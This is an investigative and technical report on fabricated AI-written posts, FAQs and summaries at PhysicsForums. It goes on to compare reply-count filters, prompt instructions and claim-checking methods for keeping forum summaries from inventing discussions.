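Hall of Dreams plotted 30,000 randomly chosen posts and looked for dates that were out of order. Some were out of order because the forum had absorbed about 150,000 posts from another site, MathHelpBoards, in 2022 and kept their original dates, or because moderators had split threads or restored deleted posts. After excluding these, the bloggers found inserted posts that began on March 11, 2023, increased in May and October, and peaked in January and February 2024. They estimated that 115,000 machine-written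 posts appeared under the names of at least 110 users.

By the bloggers' figures, the inserted posts made up 1.6% of the forum's total, so a random sample of 30,000 posts would contain about 480, enough to keep the random error within about 10%. A more serious limitation is that the numbering shows only when someone inserted a post, not who or what wrote it. To identify the writer, the bloggers relied on the text of the posts, including one dated 2007 whose supposed author claims to be a language model.

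Older copies of the site provide separate evidence. In 2019, the profile of a member called ravenprp listed 74 posts, mostly an electrical engineering student's questions about circuits and MATLAB books. The same profile later listed 2,891 posts. In the added posts, ravenprp writes as a biologist, a chemist, an aerospace engineer and a hiring manager at a chemical plant.

Bernhardt confirmed the practice but not the numbers, and his account differs from the investigation in several ways.

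| | Hall of Dreams | Bernhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written replies | About 115,000 | No figure |
| Accounts | At least 110, including regular members and Bernhardt himself | Real accounts that he took for decade-old spammers, without being certain |
| Period | Replies inserted from March 2023 to February 2024 | All three experiments took place "during the past several months" |

The description of the accounts as spammers is hard to reconcile with ravenprp's original posts. When the bloggers first contacted Bernhardt, he had called them "test accounts" and said the replies were an internal test of a bot for threads that had waited more than a year for a reply. The calculator thread that the bloggers examined most closely doesn't quite fit that explanation either, because a person had already replied to it.

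### How one invention became the source for another

In the calculator thread, a member called Springo asked in 2007 what the HP 50g, a graphing calculator, could do. By January 2025 the page contained the following text:

| Part of the page | Words | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 99 | Model |
| Springo's question | 38 | Person |
| Links to news on Phys.org | 34 | Inserted automatically |
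| Shinny_head's reply | 11 | Person |
| Reply under ravenprp's name | 164 | Model |
| FAQ | 260 | Model |

The two human posts add up to 49 of the page's 606 words, or 8%. Hall of Dreams attributed the other 92% to language models, but that includes the news links. Without them, the model's share of the page is 86%.

The bloggers traced the errors from one part of the page to another. The model apparently had only the thread's title to work from when it wrote the FAQ, which describes "GET" and "PUT" functions in something called "HP 50g Spreadsheet". The calculator's manual mentions neither the functions nor the spreadsheet. The summary at the top of the page also drew on these functions, and the FAQ was the only other place in the thread where they appeared. The bloggers concluded that the model had taken them from the FAQ:

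```
title → FAQ (invents the functions) → summary (presents them as part of the thread)
```

This order is an inference. The same overlap could have arisen if the model wrote the summary first or wrote both in one request. In any case, the functions came from a model, not from either person in the thread.

If the bloggers have the order right, the summary may have been faithful to the text the model received. Without the news links, that text (the question, the replies and the FAQ) comes to 473 words, and people wrote only about 10% of them. Someone who checked the summary against it would find support in the FAQ for the functions. The false reply causes a similar problem in a thread that had no answers, because the forum's database would show one reply. Both problems are reasons to exclude machine-written posts before summarising a thread.

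An FAQ based on a thread's title can also contradict an answer further up the page. In Pauly Man's thread *Physics Post Forum*, a member asked what had happened to a section of the site. Someone replied that it "wasn't getting much action, so we dumped it". An April 2024 copy of the thread contains machine-written answers that give the section's new location as "the Physics Department's website". PhysicsForums isn't part of a university and has no physics department.

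Across the whole site, the bloggers estimated that the false replies made up 3% of the words in posts, but that people had written only 66% of all the words once they counted summaries and FAQs. These two figures give a rough size for the summaries and FAQs:

```
posts' share of all words  = 66% / 0.97  = about 68%
summaries and FAQs         = 100% − 68%  = about 32%
false replies              = 68% × 0.03  = about 2%
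```

The false replies were the worse abuse because they attributed invented statements to real people, but the summaries and FAQs added about 15 times as much text.

### Into the search results

Regular members didn't notice the FAQs because the forum showed them only to visitors who hadn't logged in. In AxelBoldt's *Low-quality FAQ sections on closed threads*, a member reported one that was "completely wrong" below a reasonable discussion of cosmology. Another member at first mistook the FAQs for advertisements. AxelBoldt then found that Bing was quoting the FAQ in its search results, so people could read the error without visiting the forum. Bernhardt thanked AxelBoldt and removed the FAQs.

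Fabricated summaries in old threads may be widely read even if few people share them. Hall of Dreams found only three archived PhysicsForums posts that anyone, human or bot, had shared on Twitter in 2024, one of them machine-written. But some of the unanswered threads on Bernhardt's 2022 list had received tens of thousands of views. Fabrications about obscure subjects can also be harder to detect. When the bloggers searched for "HP 50g Spreadsheet", the only result was the thread containing the fabrication, so a reader trying to verify it would have found no other source.

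### The apology, and the summaries that came after it

Members learned of the investigation in February 2025 from pines-demon's *Allegations of AI misuse in PF*. Bernhardt then apologised, called his use of real accounts "shameful and unethical", and wrote that no other staff had known. He said he had cleaned the threads and removed all the generative AI components, and that the components "will not return".

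Summaries were nevertheless on the site by September 2025, when a copy of phinds' *We'll never get the unanswered count to 0* carried an "AI Thread Summary". At least one was added after the cleaning, because it appeared on sandy stone's *AI user?*, a thread started in late 2025 about a new member whom moderators banned for posting AI-written replies. By then the label had changed to "Click For Summary", which doesn't mention AI.

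Bernhardt doesn't seem to have announced the summaries' return or its terms. The closest thing to an explanation is a remark in the forum's *member and mentor appreciation thread* from December 2025, which acknowledges "some AI missteps" that year and adds that "summarization is one good use of AI". But the remark introduces a collection of members' praise and doesn't mention thread summaries. On a plain reading, the new summaries broke the promise, though they were a much smaller offence than the false replies because they had their own label and used nobody's name.

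They also contained familiar errors. In the thread *Need help in comsol multiphysics*, stephenzztant didn't know how to begin a project in COMSOL, a program for simulating physical systems, and got one reply. Readers can compare that reply with the summary in a copy from May 2026.

| In the thread | In the summary |
|---|---|
| One person replied | "Participants suggest" |
| "I have not used comsol, but I think that is the way to go" | The user admits to having no experience, but "they confidently outline a structured approach" |
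| Nobody recommended anything to read | Four "next steps", including tutorials and case studies |

The steps are accurate, since the reply did propose starting with the geometry and then setting boundary and initial conditions. But the summary presents one person's guess as the confident advice of a group. Its fixed headings probably explain the added reading list, much as required fields led models to invent reactions in Usman's experiment.

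A thread with no replies whose summary describes replies would be clearer evidence. There are two possible cases. In qcksteel's *What happened to my physics thread?*, a student complains that nobody helped before a deadline. A copy from June 2026 shows no replies, but the summary describes moderators reminding the student not to post the same question more than once. In a January 2026 copy of ZapperZ's *Mathematical Preparations*, the only post is an automatic notice about a new article, but according to the summary, "participants express enthusiasm" and praise the article as a classic.

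Neither case is certain, because the copies may have lost replies that were on the live page. The student's post doesn't mention repeated posting, so that detail may well come from a real reply. But models can invent specific details, as they did with the missing number plate in Asadi and colleagues' study. Neither copy includes a reply count, which would show whether anyone had replied.

### Telling other machines to trust the summaries

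Physics Forums also recommended its summaries to other AI systems. In July 2026, its *llms.txt*, a file of guidance for programs that read the site, placed thread summaries in the "High Confidence" group, alongside the forum's edited articles and threads in which experts reached a consensus. Full discussions between several knowledgeable members were only in the medium group. The file also listed summaries ahead of discussions as the preferred source to cite.

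For the COMSOL thread, this reverses the sensible order. A guess from someone who had never used the program would go in the file's lowest group, "Exploratory / Contextual", while a summary that calls the same guess confident would go in the highest. An AI search tool that followed the file would quote the summary and could extend the chain that began with a title in the calculator thread. It is unknown whether any tool follows the file, since such files are only requests.

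The summaries seem to have disappeared again in the summer of 2026. Bernhardt's thread *AI Enriched Problem Solving* had one in early July, but a copy from late August doesn't. The forum was redesigned in between, which may be when they disappeared. In Bernhardt's *PF Style 2026*, a banner offers visitors answers from "people, not an autocomplete", and Bernhardt explains that AI search has greatly reduced participation. Threads now show their number of replies near the top, as in an August copy of hagopbul's *The AI and Physics Forums*, so visitors can see at once whether anyone has answered, which the summaries had made harder to tell.

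Removing machine-written text from the live site doesn't remove it from copies, and one copy still contains the invented physics department. The cleaning may also have missed some replies. In stunner5000pt's *Proof Help Needed*, a student complained of getting no replies in another thread, and someone pointed out that it had plenty. A copy from November 2025 still shows the next post, which has no visible author and begins, "I apologize for the lack of responses on your thread." It reads as if a model wrote it after seeing only the student's complaint, though a careless person could have written it.

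## Can an input filter stop fabricated summaries?

The member who reported the line about "some options" asked for a filter. For threads with no replies at all, a filter solves the problem completely. Before calling the model, the software looks up the number of replies in the forum's database. If there are none, it prints a fixed sentence:

```
if reply_count(thread) == 0:
    print "No replies yet"
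else:
    ask the model for a summary
```

The filter works with any model, because no model writes the sentence shown for an unanswered thread. Better training can only make invented discussions rarer, and in OpenAI's tests with missing charts, some newer models did worse than an older one. The filter is also cheap. It replaces the model call for each unanswered thread with a database lookup, and model calls can be expensive, according to Discourse's guide to thread summaries.

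A digest takes slightly more work, since the model receives many threads in one request. The software has to remove unanswered threads from the context and write their entries itself. SamSaffron's prototype already groups posts by thread before it prints them, so the check could go there.

### Which replies to count

The filter has to take its count from the database, not from the posts the software selected for the model. A filter that counted the selected posts in the March 2024 request would have labelled 22 threads "No replies yet", and 15 of those labels would have been wrong because the thread's single selected post was a reply to an older thread.

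Post numbers aren't a safe substitute because they can skip, as in the thread that jumped from post 8 to post 11. Automatic notices can also inflate a count. *Configuring Discourse AI for Summarization*, a support thread on Discourse's forum, ends with a notice that it closed automatically 30 days after the last reply. If the software counted such notices as replies, an unanswered question would look answered once its thread closed.

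The count is also guaranteed to be accurate only at the moment the software looks it up. On a thread's own page, the software can update the count whenever someone opens the page. A digest doesn't change after it is posted, so it should say when the count was taken, as in "No replies as of 21:00 UTC".

### Thresholds in existing products

Many products set a minimum higher than one reply. They include wpForo, a forum plugin for WordPress (*AI Topic Summarization*); Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program; Atlassian's Confluence, a program for shared documents (*Summarize comments using Rovo*); Linear's issue tracker (*Comments and reactions*); Workday's employee surveys (*Concept*); and Shopify's app store (*App review summaries*, 2023).

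The last column of the table applies each rule to a single message of 1,200 characters that nobody has answered.

| Product | What it summarises | Minimum | Does the single message pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| wpForo | Forum threads | Each forum chooses a number of replies; 0 always shows the button | Only if the setting is 0 |
| Microsoft Teams | Channel threads | 1,000 characters | Yes |
| Atlassian Confluence | Unresolved comments on a page | Three comments, or more than 500 characters | Yes |
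| Linear (May 2026) | Comments on an issue | 19 comments | No |
| Workday Peakon | Survey comments | 10 comments | No |
| Shopify (July 2023) | App reviews | 100 reviews and a rating of 4.0 | No |

Length is a poor test of whether a post has been discussed. A member who describes a problem carefully and pastes in an error log can easily write 1,000 characters, so a length rule lets through unanswered posts with plenty of detail that a model can use to invent a discussion. Confluence also counts comments, but its rule accepts either three comments or 500 characters, so one long comment can pass. Requiring both would prevent this.

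wpForo's setting would work if forums used it as the company recommends. wpForo suggests a minimum of three to five replies, on the grounds that short threads don't need summaries. But with the setting at 0, a reader can request a summary of an unanswered thread, and the standard summary includes "key solutions or answers". It also includes the resolution status "if applicable", a way out that the item about solutions lacks. After Usman's results with required fields, that is a risky thing to request about a thread with no answers.

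wpForo's reason for the minimum is about usefulness, and the same seems true elsewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Facilitator Agent Brings AI-Powered Notetaking to Teams Chat* (2025) describes a trial of a Teams feature that takes notes on a chat as it develops. It produced nothing from three messages, which the article doesn't regard as a problem because anyone can follow a conversation that short. Shopify's minimum rating has even less to do with accuracy, since an app with 100 bad reviews offers as much to summarise as one with 100 good ones. None of these companies gives error rates above and below its threshold, so the numbers are no guide to how many replies a model needs.

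Some companies don't publish a minimum number of comments or reviews. Apple provides summaries for apps with "enough reviews", according to its *Ratings, reviews, and responses*. The guide to thread summaries in Slack, another workplace chat program, gives no minimum, and neither does Atlassian's *Summarize a work item's details using AI*, which covers its customer-support software. Linear's minimum of 19 comments may be out of date, because a later copy of its page, from November 2026, no longer mentions those summaries.

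### The 50-post minimum at Discourse

Discourse once had a much higher threshold, though probably not for AI summaries. In the thread *Feedback*, someone explained that Discourse had renamed its "Best Of" mode "summarize", and that it appeared on threads with at least 50 replies. This mode showed the existing posts with the most reading time, likes and replies. It could give a lopsided view of a thread, but it couldn't include invented replies because it showed only what members had written.

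When an administrator later couldn't find the AI summary button, someone in *Configuring Discourse AI for Summarization* recalled a "50 post minimum" but not when it had changed. The administrator tried threads with 57 and 276 posts, then found the button at the top of the page instead of the bottom. This doesn't show whether a minimum still applied, because both threads had more than 50 posts. A member of OpenAI's forum gives a more likely account in *When does the Summarize button show up?*, saying that the older feature required 50 replies, while the AI button appeared after the first reply.

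An administrator in that thread then explained that the button actually appeared if the reader belonged to a group with permission to create summaries, or if a summary already existed. Neither condition depends on the number of replies. Under the second, once a member with permission summarizes a nearly empty thread, everyone else can see the summary. Restricting who can create summaries controls costs, but it doesn't protect readers from bad ones.

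The setup steps in Discourse's guide, last edited in September 2026, still don't include a minimum number of posts. An independent plugin for Discourse, however, waits until a thread has a set number of posts, then writes a summary automatically and refreshes it after a further set number.

### Filters that users can bypass

Many filters control only which summaries a product shows by default. Google (2025) announced that Google Chat would display a summary automatically when a conversation had a "significant number" of unread messages. When there were fewer, readers could still press a button to get one. Gmail's automatic summaries appear where Google considers them helpful, such as on longer email threads or messages with several replies. Such filters reduce the number of summaries of threads with little content, but they don't prevent one when a reader asks for it.

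Microsoft's *Exercise*, a training page for executives, shows how easily a user can get around such a filter. Teams suggests questions for its assistant, Copilot, including "What decisions were made?", but only if the period contains enough material. If the suggestion is missing, the exercise tells readers to type the question themselves. They then ask about decisions in exactly the chats that have too little material for Teams to suggest the question. A reliable filter has to check every request before it reaches the model, however the user enters it.

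### When a filter refuses a real conversation

A strict filter causes the opposite error, withholding a summary when there is enough to summarise. Zoom customers have complained about this for years. In *AI Companion doesn't consistently generate meeting summary*, ChrisDo (2025) reported getting a summary only about half the time, although the meetings lasted 30 minutes and had clear action items. When the summary failed, the software displayed an apology and the message that "the input provided does not contain sufficient information."

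Other customers got a similar message after longer meetings. In *Meeting Summary was not generated due to insufficient transcript* (2024), one got no summary of a 35-minute call. In an earlier thread whose title begins the same way, a customer reported the problem with a 90-minute meeting in January 2025. That customer had taken no notes because the previous summary had been so good.

A short transcript can't explain all of these refusals. In March 2026, according to a later post in the August 2024 thread, a customer checked the meeting's files and found that "a very robust, full transcript WAS generated". That January, a Zoom employee had listed possible causes including a short meeting, poor audio, disabled transcription and a processing delay. Zoom apparently showed the same message for faults that need quite different fixes.

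These reports don't show how often this happens, since people whose summaries arrive normally have little reason to post. They also don't show whether a fixed threshold or the model itself caused the refusal. Customers couldn't easily find out, either. In *Using summary and AI*, Angusjd had already received the message in early 2024, and another customer asked how long a meeting had to be or how much talking it needed. Google is more open about its notes for video meetings. It recommends meetings of at least 15 minutes and warns that the summary of a shorter one may be incomplete, inaccurate or missing.

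Forums can reasonably use a stricter filter than Zoom because a reader who gets no summary can still read the thread, whereas the customer with the 90-minute meeting had no notes to fall back on. A forum also has an exact record of who posted what, so bad audio can't make a thread with ten replies look empty.

The message shown in place of a summary has to match what the software has checked. If a forum requires five replies and prints "No discussion yet" below that number, a thread with four careful answers will carry a false statement introduced by the filter. "No replies yet" is safe only when the count is zero. For the thread with four answers, the software could print "4 replies" and a link.

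### A rule that looks at who replied

A plain count treats every reply as equal, although some say nothing. Members sometimes "bump" a thread, which means posting a word or two to move it back to the top of the forum's list. A bot may post a greeting. The following rule ignores both, and it compares the replies in the database with those that the model will receive:

```
visible = replies in the database that readers can see,
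          except automatic notices
people  = visible, except posts by bots or marked as machine-written
others  = people, except posts by the thread's author
full    = posts in others with at least 10 words of their own,
          or marked as the solution
sent    = posts in full that will reach the model

if others is empty:
    print "No replies from other members yet"
    restate the question
else if sent is empty:
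    print the number of posts in others + " replies, not summarised here"
    restate the question
else if sent has one author:
    summarise as a question and one member's reply
else:
    summarise what the members replied
```

"Words of their own" excludes links, signatures and quotations from earlier posts. In the last two branches, the software should also always send the opening post, even if it is older than the period the digest covers, so that the model doesn't have to work out the question from the title.

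The table compares the rule with two simpler ones on five versions of the thread about broken images. Both simpler rules count every reply in the database.

| What happened after the question | At least one reply | At least three replies | The rule above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replied | No summary | No summary | "No replies from other members yet" |
| The author posted "Anyone?" | Summary | No summary | "No replies from other members yet" |
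| A bot asked for the version number | Summary | No summary | "No replies from other members yet" |
| One member explained how to restore the images | Summary | No summary | A question and one member's reply |
| Three members replied in full after the digest's period closed | Summary of the question alone | Summary of the question alone | "3 replies, not summarised here" |

A filter that requires at least one reply still lets through threads whose only replies are bumps or bot posts, so the model again has no exchange to summarise. Raising the minimum to three blocks those threads but also hides a single useful answer, which is the sort of mistake Zoom's customers complained about.

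Neither simple rule handles the last thread. Both rules call the model because the database contains three replies, but the date limit keeps those replies out of the context. Counting only the selected posts would prevent the call, but the software would then wrongly print that nobody had replied. The software needs the database count to state whether anyone has replied, and the count of selected posts to decide whether there is enough to summarise. Workday also bases that decision on the selected text, applying its minimum of ten to the comments that remain after a manager has filtered them by question or survey round.

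The ten-word minimum is a guess, and nobody seems to have tested which number works best. The only human reply in the PhysicsForums calculator thread had 11 words, so a minimum of 15 would have excluded it. Even a ten-word minimum can exclude a useful reply, such as the four-word "Clear your browser cache", which may be all that a member needs. Unless somebody had marked that reply as the solution, the entry would mention one reply without summarising it. Little is lost, because the entry is still true and the reader can open the thread. For languages such as Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, the minimum should be in characters.

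Google Chat offers a precedent for excluding bots, since it doesn't summarize messages with apps. On a forum, though, machine-written text can also come from a person's account. The moderator of OpenAI's forum who had asked about the summary button spent several days choosing threads and posting AI summaries in them as replies, and suggested labelling such replies so that later summaries would ignore them. Without such labels, the rule would count these replies, just as it would have counted the false replies at PhysicsForums, which carried the names of real members.

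If a member solves their own problem and returns to write "Fixed: I had forgotten to copy the uploads folder", the printed sentence is still correct, because nobody else has replied, but it leaves out the answer. The software should therefore give the model all of that member's posts and instruct it to include any solution the member reports along with the question.

### What to do with the threads the filter removes

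A digest could list these threads under their own heading, with the titles as links, rather than leave them out and hide the questions that most need a reader. The software can produce this list without a model, so nothing in it can be invented.

Titles don't always tell readers enough. "SEO Problems", from the March request, could be about almost anything to do with search engines. An excerpt from the opening post isn't always better, since the first sentence of the invented thread mentions a restored backup but not the broken images. The model can help here by restating the question in one sentence, while the software supplies the line about replies:

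> No replies from other members as of 21:00 UTC
>
> Images broken after restoring a backup: a member restored a backup on a new server and wants to know how to get the uploaded images back.

The request for this sentence should contain only the author's posts and shouldn't mention discussions, outcomes or solutions offered by others. The model could still misstate the question or invent a reply, but the request no longer encourages it to invent one, and readers would see any invented reply directly below a line that contradicts it. A forum can avoid the risk entirely by printing the title instead of using the model.

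Some threads without replies are announcements or blog articles that don't need one, so the heading should say "No replies yet" rather than "Help needed", or the list should cover only the support categories. Others are questions only a few hours old. Volunteers would probably find a list of questions that have gone a full day without an answer more useful, and the software could print it once a day instead of in all three digests.

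The digest's instructions also have to change. The filter leaves fewer threads to fill a fixed target, such as Discourse's 25 links, so the software should base the target on the number of threads that remain or drop the target.

### Errors in threads that pass

An input filter doesn't affect how the model summarizes a thread that has real replies. The COMSOL thread at PhysicsForums, a question with one reply, would pass the filter. A model could still write "participants suggest", as the summary of that thread did, or turn a guess into confident advice.

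A higher minimum reply count would mean fewer summaries and so probably fewer errors in total, but it wouldn't necessarily make each summary more reliable. Belem and colleagues' results with larger sets of documents suggest that longer threads may make summaries less reliable. Counting replies also can't detect when a thread with 60 replies about backups doesn't answer the question in its title.

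A thread's text may not include its outcome, even one that everyone accepts. According to the May 2026 version of its guide, Linear writes a short summary when somebody marks a comment thread as resolved without a closing comment. If there is a closing comment, Linear treats it as the final word and writes no summary. The model therefore writes a summary only when nobody has written down how the matter ended. Such a thread may contain a dozen real comments from five people, enough to pass any sensible filter, while the decision was made in a meeting. To catch an invented decision there, a person or program has to compare the finished summary with the comments.

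## Can instructions and output checks catch the rest?

Two other remedies work on threads that pass an input filter. The forum can tell the model what to do when material is missing, or it can check the summary against the posts before publishing it.

### One added instruction

The most encouraging evidence that instructions help comes from *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the November 2026 pilot study mentioned earlier. It used five questions, each with three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the applicant needs, and whether their grades are good enough. Each question came with six versions of the reference material, each covering one, two or all three parts. Each model answered all 30 combinations five times.

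Some versions could mislead a model. One stated that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement, but didn't explain what the surcharge pays for, so a model could easily conclude that the family's healthcare would then be free.

The models answered with and without an added instruction, which began "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to say so if the material didn't cover part of the question.

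| Result | Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Haiku 4.5, with instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim about an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Unsupported claim added to a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered part left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

With the instruction, Llama withheld about one in 14 of the answers that the material supported, while Haiku withheld none. A digest written with Llama's level of caution would leave out some real replies.

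Haiku also graded all the answers. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded them again, the rates for uncovered parts with the instruction were still 2% and 9%. But Sonnet found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's covered parts and 19% of Llama's. Most of the remaining errors made the material sound more definite than it was, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". The PhysicsForums summary that turned a guess about COMSOL into a confident recommendation made the same kind of error, so this instruction might not have prevented it.

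The instruction restricts the model to its material and tells it what to write when information is missing. The accuracy rule in SamSaffron's prototype included only the restriction. The pilot didn't test the two parts separately, so it doesn't show whether the restriction alone would have been enough.

A version for digests could read, "Report only what these posts contain. If a question has no reply here, describe the question and stop." It shouldn't have the model say that nobody replied, because the software may have left replies out. Nobody seems to have tested such an instruction on forum threads, and the pilot tested only two models, on cases written by one person. The pilot's basic prompt was also neutral, whereas in March 2024 Discourse asked the model for topics "raised and discussed" and prohibited denials. A forum should remove such wording before adding an instruction that contradicts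 it.

### When the format contradicts the instruction

Usman's experiment also used Llama 3.1 8B, and a similar instruction made no difference there once the answer had required fields. In the pilot, the model was writing prose, so it could indicate that something was missing, which a fixed list of sentiments doesn't allow.

Many formats fall between these two, such as a list with a minimum length. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested what models do when a document has too few items to fill such a list. In one case, an email contained a single request and the format required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence that requested nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

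Researchers asked eight open models to list items from 558 documents, including emails, meeting transcripts and product reviews. For documents with too few items, 34.5% of the lists were too long when the prompt set no minimum, and 55.4% were too long when it did. Telling the models to list whatever was available if there were fewer items than the minimum lowered the figure to about 31%, but the share of real items they missed rose from 17.0% to 24.3%.

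Their closest equivalent to an unanswered thread is a set of 105 documents with no relevant items. The models should have returned an empty list or a placeholder such as "N/A".

| Request | Share of lists with at least one false item |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% |
| At least one item | 42.3% |
| At least one item, but fewer is fine | 31.8% |
| At least one item, enforced by the software | 82.4% |
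| At least one item, enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

Even the best of these requests produced a false item in 30% of cases, compared with 0% and 6% in the pilot. The gap doesn't show that one instruction is better than the other, because the two smallest of the eight models caused much of the error in some conditions, and extracting a list is a different task from answering a question. But it does suggest that a forum shouldn't expect the pilot's results from its own model and format.

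Qwen3.5-9B padded its lists more often when it reasoned before answering, even though its reasoning mentioned the shortage of items in 88% to 89% of the padded cases. For a digest, removing the requirement for a minimum number of links or discussions is safer than adding an instruction to ignore it.

### How to check a summary claim by claim

An instruction acts before the model writes, so the forum still can't tell whether a particular summary is right. An output check compares the summary with its source, usually in three steps:

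1. Split the summary into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Find the posts that could support each claim.
3. Test whether those posts entail the claim, meaning that someone who accepted the posts would also have to accept the claim.

Suppose that one member answers the invented question about broken images: "Check whether you copied the uploads folder. The backup may not include it." The model then writes, "Members discussed several fixes, and copying the uploads folder solved the problem." The check would give these results:

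| Claim | Relevant post | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| More than one member proposed fixes | Post 2, the only reply | No |
| Several fixes came up | Post 2, which contains one | No |
| Someone suggested the uploads folder | Post 2 | Yes |
| Copying the folder solved the problem | None | No |

The thread has a real reply, so it would pass a simple reply-count filter, but three of the summary's four claims are unsupported. The software could reject the summary or keep only the supported claim.

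A language model normally performs the first and third steps, so one summary can require several extra calls. The person who described Discourse's plans for validation was worried about these extra calls. Some systems also use more than one model per claim. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checker in which two models read every claim, and a third joins them unless both are confident that the source supports it. The third model was needed for about 80% of the claims in the paper's test, so the average claim required at least 2.8 readings.

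A check can also wrongly reject a correct summary. "Nobody has replied" doesn't follow from the text of an opening post, so a strict checker may call it unsupported. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports a similar problem with RAGAS, a widely used tool that measures how much of an answer its source supports. RAGAS marked down all 20 answers tested, including five that the study's author considered free of unsupported claims. It penalised statements such as "I don't have that information". A forum should therefore give the checker the reply count as evidence, or have the software write the line about replies and leave it out of the check.

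### How accurate are the checkers?

Hobbs and Hinson tested their system, which their company sells, on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims that people have compared with source documents. Its main score is balanced accuracy:

```
balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted
                     + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2
```

A checker that accepted everything would score 50%. GauntletScore reached 79.5% in November 2026, matching the best system on the public leaderboard. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024. Newer systems have improved on that by only about two points.

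The summaries of broadcast interviews and of meetings are the two parts of the collection that most closely resemble forum threads, because they summarize conversations.

| Checker | Interviews: false claims caught | Interviews: sound claims rejected | Meetings: false claims caught | Meetings: sound claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 58% | 9% | 73% | 12% |
| Its first model alone | 47% | 2% | 65% | 3% |
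| Its second model alone | 43% | 3% | 61% | 3% |

The combined system caught more errors than either model alone, but it also rejected about four times as many sound claims. It still missed about two in five false claims about interviews and more than a quarter of those about meetings. These miss rates are based on 172 false claims for interviews and 150 for meetings, so they could be off by several percentage points.

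*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for two inexpensive general models. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels on 86% to 89% of news summaries across two collections. The results on the larger collection are less impressive than they look, because 81.6% of its summaries were sound and a checker that approved everything would have scored the same. The smaller collection was split almost evenly between sound and faulty summaries, so the models' scores of 86% and 88% there are more impressive.

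Atasoy and colleagues also found reasons to distrust the labels. Two people reviewed the cases where both models disagreed with the original label, and they sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. The reviewers had read the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Still, some of the errors counted against checkers in benchmarks are probably errors in the labels.

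Results are worse for summaries chosen to be difficult. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries on which existing checkers disagreed, and the best checker tested had a balanced accuracy of 58%. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared seven methods on FaithBench and other collections. The best was GPT-5 mini with reasoning and an ordinary prompt. Its F1 score at identifying sentences with errors averaged 0.69 over six kinds of task but was only 0.49 on FaithBench.

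These numbers don't form a single ranking. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that benchmarks differ in what they count as an error and whether they score words, claims or whole answers. Even two tests that score claims may not be comparable, because the result depends on how each test splits the text into claims. A forum would learn more from running a checker on a few hundred of its own summaries than from choosing the checker with the highest published score.

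Huang and Lane also found that specialised checkers trained on one collection often did very well on it and poorly elsewhere, partly because they flagged errors about as often as errors had occurred in their training data. None of the collections in these studies consists of summaries of unanswered threads.

### Why "some options were discussed" is a hard claim

The line from Discourse's digest could go undetected at any of the three steps. At the first, the software may not extract it as a claim. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) includes a prompt for splitting conversation summaries that tells the model to skip vague judgements such as "the discussion was productive" unless the summary gives evidence for them. Under a checklist in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), vague descriptions also don't count as verifiable. "Some options were discussed" can be checked,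 since it is false if nobody replied, but a model could easily group it with "the discussion was productive".

At the second step, the line contains no name, number or remedy to search for. If the checker searches the whole digest, it will find plenty of posts in which members discuss options. The software can prevent this by giving the checker only the posts from the thread being summarized.

At the third step, no post contradicts the claim, so the checker has to detect that a reply is missing. Models detect missing text less reliably than added text, as the AbsenceBench results showed. The checker may also treat its input as only part of the thread.

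Huang and Lane provide some evidence that vague overstatement is hard to catch. GPT-5 mini completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that people had marked as errors. Another model sorted the missed passages by type and attributed 64% to mistakes in the human labels. Overgeneralisation was the largest remaining group, at 14% of all missed passages, ahead of unsupported details at 11%. Presenting one member's question as a discussion is a kind of overgeneralisation.

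The choice of checking model also affects how many subtle unsupported claims are caught. In the pilot on partly covered questions, Haiku answered the covered parts without any added instruction. When it checked those answers, it found unsupported additions in 25% of them, while Sonnet found them in 56%. A forum that uses one cheap model both to write and to check its summaries could miss many overstatements.

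A good checker should do better than these figures suggest when it only has to compare the false line with the opening post, because the post is short and plainly has one author. Nobody seems to have measured how much better. If the software also adds a note to the checker's input that the thread has no replies, the false line contradicts the evidence and is easy to catch, but software that has the reply count can catch it without a model.

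### Rules based on post numbers

Forum posts have numbers and known authors, so ordinary code can check some claims that are difficult for a model to check. The summariser has to cite the posts behind each sentence. The code can then confirm that every cited post exists and that any claim that people discussed something cites posts by at least two authors.

Both rules should be stricter. A cited post may exist but belong to another thread, so the software should accept only posts from the same thread that the model received. Two authors are enough to support a claim that an exchange took place, but not every plural. In the COMSOL thread, the question and the reply had different authors, so "Participants suggest" would pass the two-author rule even though only one person replied. A sentence about what several members suggested should cite at least two people other than the person who asked.

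```
for each sentence in the summary:
    if it cites no post, or a post from this thread
       that the model did not receive:
        reject the summary
    if it names a member who wrote none of the cited posts:
        reject the summary
    if it reports an exchange
       and the cited posts have fewer than two authors:
        reject the summary
    if it reports suggestions by several members
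       and fewer than two cited authors are repliers:
        reject the summary
```

Posts from other threads also fail the first test, since they aren't on the thread's list of received posts. "Repliers" excludes the thread's author, and the software should ignore bots and posts such as "+1", as the input filter does. Otherwise a question followed by "+1" would count as an exchange.

The software also needs to recognise when a summary describes an exchange. A list of words such as "discussed", "debated", "suggested" and "participants" would catch the known examples, but it would miss "opinions varied". The model could instead label each sentence as a question, a reply or an exchange, but then the check would depend on the model labelling its own sentences correctly.

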